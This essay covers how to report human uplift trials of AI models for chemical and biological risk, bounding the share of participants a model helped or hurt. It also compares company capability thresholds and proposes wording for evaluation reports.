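Suppose 20 people in 1,000 would succeed at a task without a model and 20 would succeed with it. If they are the same 20 people, the model has changed no one's outcome. If only five people are in both groups, the model has helped 15 people and hurt another 15. The average effect is zero in both cases, and from the trial we can conclude only that the model helped between 0% and 2% of people.

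In the second case, the 15 people whom the model hurt still have their skills and fail only when they rely on the model, so they are still *able* to do the task in the ordinary sense. The number of able people has risen from 20 to 35. The number of people a model makes newly able to do something therefore depends on the share helped, and the average effect gives only a minimum for that share.

The difference matters if the new people are more dangerous or harder to detect. For example, a government might keep track of people with specialist training and miss the 15 who no longer need that training. Researchers could detect part of this change from average effects within groups. If the success rate rose among people without training and fell among those with it, they could see the problem without knowing the share helped. But they couldn't use averages to detect turnover among people who look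 alike on everything they measured.

### Whether the model caused a particular success

After someone uses a model in an attack, investigators may ask whether the attacker would have failed without the model. The relevant figure is the share of people who succeeded with access but would have failed without it, and a trial may barely narrow that share. On the Active Site core tasks, it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

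An investigator may know much more about the case than a trial would reveal. Chat logs might show that the attacker was stuck until the model found an error, or had solved the problem before asking. A company can decide whether to release a model without knowing the share helped, because it needs to predict the number of attacks rather than explain one that has happened.

### What the companies' thresholds refer to

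Several AI companies publish capability thresholds at which a model requires stronger safeguards. The table compares the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Company | Wording | Average or share? | Compared with |
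|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Neither | Not stated |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that "enables them to create" known threats | Neither, but closest to the share helped | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google | uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | Average | A world without generative AI |

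Anthropic's threshold doesn't specify how many people the model must help, or whether "help" means a higher chance of success or just faster work. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paraphrases the threshold as the ability to meaningfully help "someone with a basic technical background". Taken literally, this wording requires only one such person, so a lower bound above zero on the share helped would show that the model meets the threshold. Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version of the policy as current in December.

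The same policy recommends an industry-wide standard that individual users and small teams should not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This seems to limit the average effect, and would be stricter if it applied to each user separately. An average rise of two percentage points could come from 2% of users going from certain failure to certain success, so some users could become much more dangerous even if the average effect is small.

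OpenAI describes people who could not create a threat with older tools but could with the model, which is almost the definition of someone helped. It doesn't specify what fraction of novices must fit this description. In the next column, OpenAI describes the risk as an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, and the average effect is more relevant to that.

This wording dates from April 2025 and may change. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It was still applying the existing thresholds on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity.

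Google's "expected harm" is an average over all possible outcomes, so the average effect is the right figure to take from a trial. Estimating the harm also requires knowing how many people would try and how much damage each success would do. The share helped matters only if attackers would choose between routes better than the participants did. The wording in the table is for severe harm. Google also has a lower level for models that create a "material risk" of attacks causing significant but not severe harm.

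When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do and how well their developers safeguard them. An internet-only control arm is the wrong comparison for that decision. If attackers could already use a similar model, the new one might help them much less than it helped the trial's participants on average.

None of the three thresholds contains a number, so people who knew the exact share helped could still disagree about whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic already treats recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold in the table, so its decisions about them depend on a higher threshold.

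A model reaches Anthropic's higher threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The comparison is, for example, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold therefore concerns the same team's results with and without newer models, but again it doesn't specify what share of teams the model must help. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 did not reach it because of weaknesses that limited the model's ability to replace scarce expertise. A trial that tested this threshold directly would have to randomize teams, and there are few such teams to recruit.

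### Volunteers are not attackers

The thresholds concern people who might build a weapon, while trials recruit volunteers for harmless tasks. Most of the Active Site participants were undergraduates, whose training is close to the "basic technical background" that Anthropic and OpenAI have in mind. But an attacker may be more persistent than these students and may have more than eight weeks.

Other differences make the task harder for an attacker. The participants had no reason to work in secret, and they had a fully equipped laboratory and models without safety classifiers. It isn't clear whether these differences together would make the model's effect larger or smaller.

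The average effect has the same problem, because both success rates could be different among attackers than among trial participants. Reweighting can correct for differences in education or experience, but not for determination or malice if nobody in the trial had them. The upper limit of 5.2% on the core tasks is especially hard to transfer, because it was low only because about one participant in twenty succeeded with access. If 30% of attackers would succeed with access, the model could make the difference for up to 30% of all attackers.

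Access to a model may also change how many people try. Suppose 100 people would attempt a task without a model, and 5% would succeed. If the model makes the task look easier and another 100 people attempt it, with the same 5% success rate, there will be ten successes instead of five. This could happen even if the model made no difference to anyone's result once they started. An uplift trial can't detect the extra five successes, because researchers ask everyone in both arms to attempt the task.

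## How an evaluation report should state the result

Calculating the bounds on the share of people the model helped takes a minute or two if the reader knows how many people passed in each arm. AI companies often leave those counts out of their reports.

### What system cards print

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed a trial for only one company, Anthropic, so Anthropic's system cards are the natural place to check current practice. The table shows six evaluations with human participants, taken from three of the company's 2026 cards.

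| Evaluation | Participants | Worked without the model | Main published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, virology protocol | 28 biologists | 6 | Average number of critical failures; best protocol |
| Mythos 5, chemistry | 10 chemists | 3 | "Significant uplift"; typical rating of uplift |
| Mythos 5, biological scenario | 5 teams of three | None described | Teams' own ratings of uplift |
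| Mythos 5, crop protection | 6 pairs | None described | Ranking of pairs; estimated time saved |
| Mythos 5.1, expert red-teaming | A panel of experts | None described | Each expert's rating |
| Mythos 5.1, crop protection | 5 pairs | None described | Specialists compared with generalists |

Only the first two compared people who had the model with people who didn't. For the chemistry trial, Anthropic published neither the number of successes in each group nor the ten scores. Anthropic also calls the biological scenario exercise an uplift trial, though it describes no team that worked without the model. The five teams rated the model's help as moderate to high on most steps, and every plan had critical gaps.

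The crop exercise gives some results by expertise. Each biologist worked with an expert in language models on a plan to protect a crop from disease. In the Mythos 5 version, two of the three pairs with a generalist outscored all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. In the Mythos 5.1 version, Anthropic found the specialists slightly ahead. But every pair in both versions had the model, so the generalists might have matched the specialists without it too. Testing this would require pairs of both kinds working without the model.

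Two published figures from these exercises concern what would have happened without AI. Graders of the Mythos 5 exercise estimated that the pairs' 16 hours of work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. After the Mythos 5.1 exercise, seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. This second figure consists of people's guesses about their own missing outcome, though it could be mistaken for the share of participants the model helped. METR's programmers guessed wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. Such ratings are worth publishing, but a report should label them as opinions.

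The red-teaming results for Mythos 5.1 are better presented. Anthropic plotted each expert's rating as a separate dot on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the three chemists gave the model a 3, which means it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. Reporting only the average of 2 would have hidden this disagreement. A similar plot of individual outcomes, with one panel for each trial arm, would be enough to calculate Makarov bounds.

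*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) picks out four evaluations from OpenAI's November card. Three test the model by itself, and in the fourth, two experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous ideas out of it. None of the four compares people with and without the model.

No published report of an uplift trial appears to state limits on the share of people the model helped. Readers can calculate these limits for the Active Site and Los Alamos trials, because the published results are enough to recover the number of successes in each arm. Readers can't calculate them for the chemistry trial of Mythos 5.

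Secrecy is part of the explanation. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, nine were public, four were under review, and the researchers expected three never to be published because of security or commercial concerns. Published results also often omit details of their methods for safety reasons. Safety is a good reason to withhold a protocol or a grading rubric, but a poor reason to withhold the number of people who passed, since nobody can learn how to do the task from knowing that, say, three of seven people passed.

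Companies may also have to rely on old results for longer. Anthropic now says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. If a company relies on last year's trial, outsiders need the counts from that trial to judge whether it still supports the conclusion.

### What existing guidance asks for

CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials in medicine, includes the result in each arm and the size of the effect with its precision, and for pass-or-fail outcomes, both the absolute and the relative effect. The 2025 edition keeps these items. A report that includes them for a pass-or-fail outcome contains everything needed to calculate the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, although the bounds themselves aren't on the checklist. For scores, researchers can satisfy the checklist by summarizing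 each arm with an average, which isn't enough to calculate Makarov bounds.

STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, initially focused on chemical and biological threats. It covers benchmarks but explicitly excludes randomized trials with people. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) offer 33 guidelines for such trials, but acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

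Several of the guidelines would make it much easier to bound the share of participants the model helped. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to measure expertise, experience with AI and performance on a preliminary task before assignment, and to balance the arms on the first two. They also ask for anonymized data on each participant, which would let anyone calculate every range in the preceding sections. I think this is the most useful of the 33 requests.

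Two other guidelines ask for something a two-arm trial can't deliver. One calls for the "range of individual effects" and another for their variance, and both require knowing each person's result with and without the model. For a pass-or-fail task, each person's effect is +1 if access helped them, −1 if it hurt them and 0 otherwise, so:

variance of individual effects = share helped + share hurt − (average effect)²

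In the Active Site cell-culture task, the average effect was 0.136. If the models helped 13.6% of people and hurt nobody, the variance of the effect across people would be 0.117. If they helped 44.7% and hurt 31.2%, it would be 0.741. The standard deviation could therefore be anything from 34 to 86 percentage points. A researcher can report that range, but giving a single number would require an assumption about how each person's result with the models relates to their result without them.

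Kelly and colleagues warn that an average effect can hide harm to some subgroups. They recommend testing whether the effect differs between subgroups, which they note takes roughly four times as many people as testing the overall effect. For bounds, the researcher also needs to publish each subgroup's success rate in each arm, because the difference between subgroup effects doesn't determine whether using subgroup results narrows the bounds.

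Kelly and colleagues also propose requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI. This would reduce false alarms, but it would also leave more trials without a "significant" result, and careless readers of a safety report may take each of these as proof that the model is harmless. They suggest replacing the word "significant" with graded labels such as "suggestive" and "strong".

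One practitioner who spoke to Paskov and colleagues pointed out that studies measure how well people use AI now, while decision-makers often want to know how well people will use the same model after a few years of practice. Better statistics won't solve this problem. The practitioner wanted researchers to separate the two questions and say which one they are answering. The same model can help a different share of people now than it would after they have had years of practice.

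### A proposed order of statement

The order below is a proposal, and no standards body has adopted it.

1. Define the share. Name the people, the resources in each arm, the model and the deadline, as in "the share of participants who would complete the task within eight weeks with access and fail to do so without it".
2. Give the number of people who passed and failed in each arm, counting dropouts, or the full table of scores.
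3. Give the average effect with its confidence interval.
4. Give the limits on the share helped and the share hurt that follow from step 2 alone.
5. Give the limits again using covariates named in advance, with the counts for each group.
6. Add confidence limits to each range for the share helped, and name the method.
7. Give any narrower figure last, with its assumption in the same sentence.

Steps 2 to 4 take three or four sentences. A report can skip step 5 if the researchers recorded nothing useful before assignment, and step 7 if they have no assumption they are willing to defend.

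The order matters because people who quote a report usually quote one number. If the first figure is "14%, assuming the model hurt nobody", a journalist or minister who repeats it will drop the assumption. An executive summary with room for only one sentence should give both the average effect and the range from step 6.

Step 4 should include the share of people the model hurt, even when a safety team cares only about help. With pass-or-fail outcomes this share is easy to calculate, and it helps readers judge the upper limit on the share helped. If the model helped 45% of people, it must also have hurt 31%, and readers can decide whether that is believable.

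### Model sentences

Take the earlier example of a trial split evenly between novices and experienced people, and suppose it had 400 participants in each arm. The evaluators could write:

> With access to the model, 260 of 400 participants completed the task (65%), compared with 180 of 400 without it (45%). Access raised the success rate by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 25). It turned failure into success for between 20% and 55% of participants, and success into failure for between 0% and 35%. When we account for prior experience, recorded before assignment, these ranges narrow to 20–30% and 0–10%. Allowing for sampling error, access helped between 15% and 34% of participants.

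The evaluation report would then give the counts by group. Among novices, 80 of 200 succeeded with access and 20 of 200 without it. Among experienced people, 180 of 200 succeeded with access and 160 of 200 without it. For brevity, the paragraph gives confidence limits only for the narrower range. The limits for the wider range, which doesn't use experience, would be 15% and 58%.

If the evaluators want to go further, they might add:

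> The upper estimate falls from 30% to 27% if people who would succeed without the model are at least as likely to succeed with it as people with the same experience who would fail without it.

A null result needs the same ingredients. Here is one way to report the three core tasks in the Active Site trial:

> Four of 77 participants with access to the models completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without access. The average effect was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −10 to 7), so we can't tell whether access raised or lowered the success rate. Between 0% and 5.2% of participants would complete all three tasks with access but not without it, or up to about 13% allowing for sampling error.

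The last sentence is the one a safety team needs, because it puts a ceiling on the share helped.

For a scored result, suppose 900 people in each arm took the task with the four-point rubric.

| Score | Without access | With access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 180 |
| 1 | 270 | 270 |
| 2 | 180 | 270 |
| 3 | 90 | 180 |

The text beside the table could read:

> The average score was 1.5 with access and 1.0 without it, a difference of 0.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.59). Before the trial, we chose two points as the smallest gain that would matter. Access raised scores by at least two points for between 0% and 50% of participants, or up to 60% allowing for sampling error.

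That range is wide despite the 1,800 participants. The evaluators may be able to report a more useful result by using a pass mark. If a score of 2 counts as a pass, 50% of people passed with access and 30% without it, so access brought between 20% and 50% of people up to the mark. Allowing for sampling error widens this range only to about 16% to 53%. The two results measure different things, and someone should choose the main one before seeing the scores.

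Very small trials call for fewer words. For the twelve people who used Mythos Preview in the virology trial, an honest summary would be:

> Access to the model enabled none of these 12 participants to produce a protocol without critical failures. It could still enable up to 22% of similar people to do so.

The 22% is a one-sided 95% limit. With only twelve people, I'd leave out the results by expertise.

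### Three faulty sentences

"The model helped 14% of participants." Someone might write this about cell culture in the Active Site trial. The 14% is the average effect, which equals the share helped only if access hurt nobody. Adding "at least" doesn't quite repair the sentence, because the confidence interval for the average effect includes zero. A correct version is:

> Access raised the observed success rate by 14 percentage points. The models helped between 14% and 45% of participants if we take the success rates as exact, and between 0% and 56% if we allow for sampling error.

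Readers of medical reports can make the same mistake with the "number needed to treat", which is 1 divided by the average effect. For cell culture it is about seven, meaning one extra success for every seven people given access. It doesn't mean that access helped exactly one person in seven.

If an effect isn't statistically significant, the report shouldn't conclude that the model helped no one. A non-significant result doesn't establish that the average effect is zero, as Kelly and colleagues warn in their advice on wording. Even if the average effect were zero, the model might have helped some people and hurt equally many.

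Guidance usually covers the first error but not the second. For example, Kelly and colleagues suggest that researchers who expect little or no effect consider an equivalence test, which checks whether the average effect is small enough to ignore. A very large trial with a success rate of exactly 50% in both arms would pass any such test, even if the model had helped half of the participants.

Active Site worded its own result more carefully. It reported no statistically significant advantage from the models on the core tasks and a positive trend in the results as a whole. To be complete, it also needed to state the 5.2% upper limit.

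"Participants were four times better, so most benefited." This one would come from the headline figure of 4.16 in the trial of novices on biology questions, where accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%. A better sentence is:

> Access to models turned between 12% and 17% of attempts from wrong to right, so at least 70% of the right answers people gave with access were due to that access.

The word "most" can therefore be correct for right answers and wrong for attempts. For people, the two accuracies leave the matter open.

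Suppose instead that each person makes one attempt and access to the model quadruples the success rate. If fewer than one person in eight succeeds without access, fewer than half succeed with it, so the model can't have helped most people. If more than one in six succeeds without access, the success rate rises by more than 50 percentage points, so the model must have helped most people. Between one in eight and one in six, the data are consistent with either answer. Readers who are told only that people did "four times better" can't work out which case applies, because they don't know the success rate without access.

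### Are the ranges too wide to be useful?

The limits on the share of people helped are sometimes very wide. For finishing on the first attempt in the Los Alamos trial, the confidence limits were 0% and 88%. Reporting them is still better than reporting only the success rates, 60% against 20%, and letting readers draw their own conclusions. But the evaluators should add that the trial was too small to measure the share helped, and use the rest of the page to describe what they saw people do.

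In larger trials, even a wide range can be enough to tell whether a result exceeds a threshold. Suppose a company decides beforehand that it would worry if a model helped more than 10% of people. In the example paragraph for the positive result, even the widest range, 15% to 58%, is entirely above 10%. The result for the core tasks is less clear, because the estimated upper limit is below 10% but rises above it once sampling error is included.

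Evaluators can often predict from a pilot study how wide the bounds will be, and then decide whether a pre-test is worth the extra work. When a decision depends only on the average effect, as release decisions often do, one line on the bounds is enough.

People who object to the width of the range usually have a narrower estimate in mind, which depends on an assumption about how each person's result with the model relates to their result without it. Reporting only that estimate leaves the relationship just as uncertain and makes the assumption harder for readers to notice.

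### Will readers mistake them for confidence intervals?

Many readers will probably mistake the range for a confidence interval, since both look like "14% to 45%". Readers of a confidence interval generally treat the middle as the best guess, but the middle of the cell-culture range is 29%, and nothing in the trial favors it over 15% or 40%. Readers may also expect a bigger trial to shrink the range, and a funder who believes this could waste a lot of money on one.

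Researchers who combine studies could make a worse mistake by treating the bounds as a confidence interval. Their software often converts a 95% confidence interval into a standard error by dividing its width by 3.92. Given the cell-culture bounds, it would produce a standard error of about eight percentage points. A trial with the same success rates and a hundred times as many people would have bounds of the same width, so the software would give it no extra weight. Anyone pooling trials should start from the counts in each arm and calculate the bounds afterwards.

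Wording helps a little. "Between 14% and 45%" is better than "29% ± 16", and evaluators can keep the phrase "confidence interval" for sampling error alone. A plain sentence beside the range probably helps more:

> The range would remain even if we tested a million people, because we never see the same person both with and without the model.

A chart can show the estimated limits as a solid bar, with thin lines at each end for sampling error. The bar should not have a dot in the middle.
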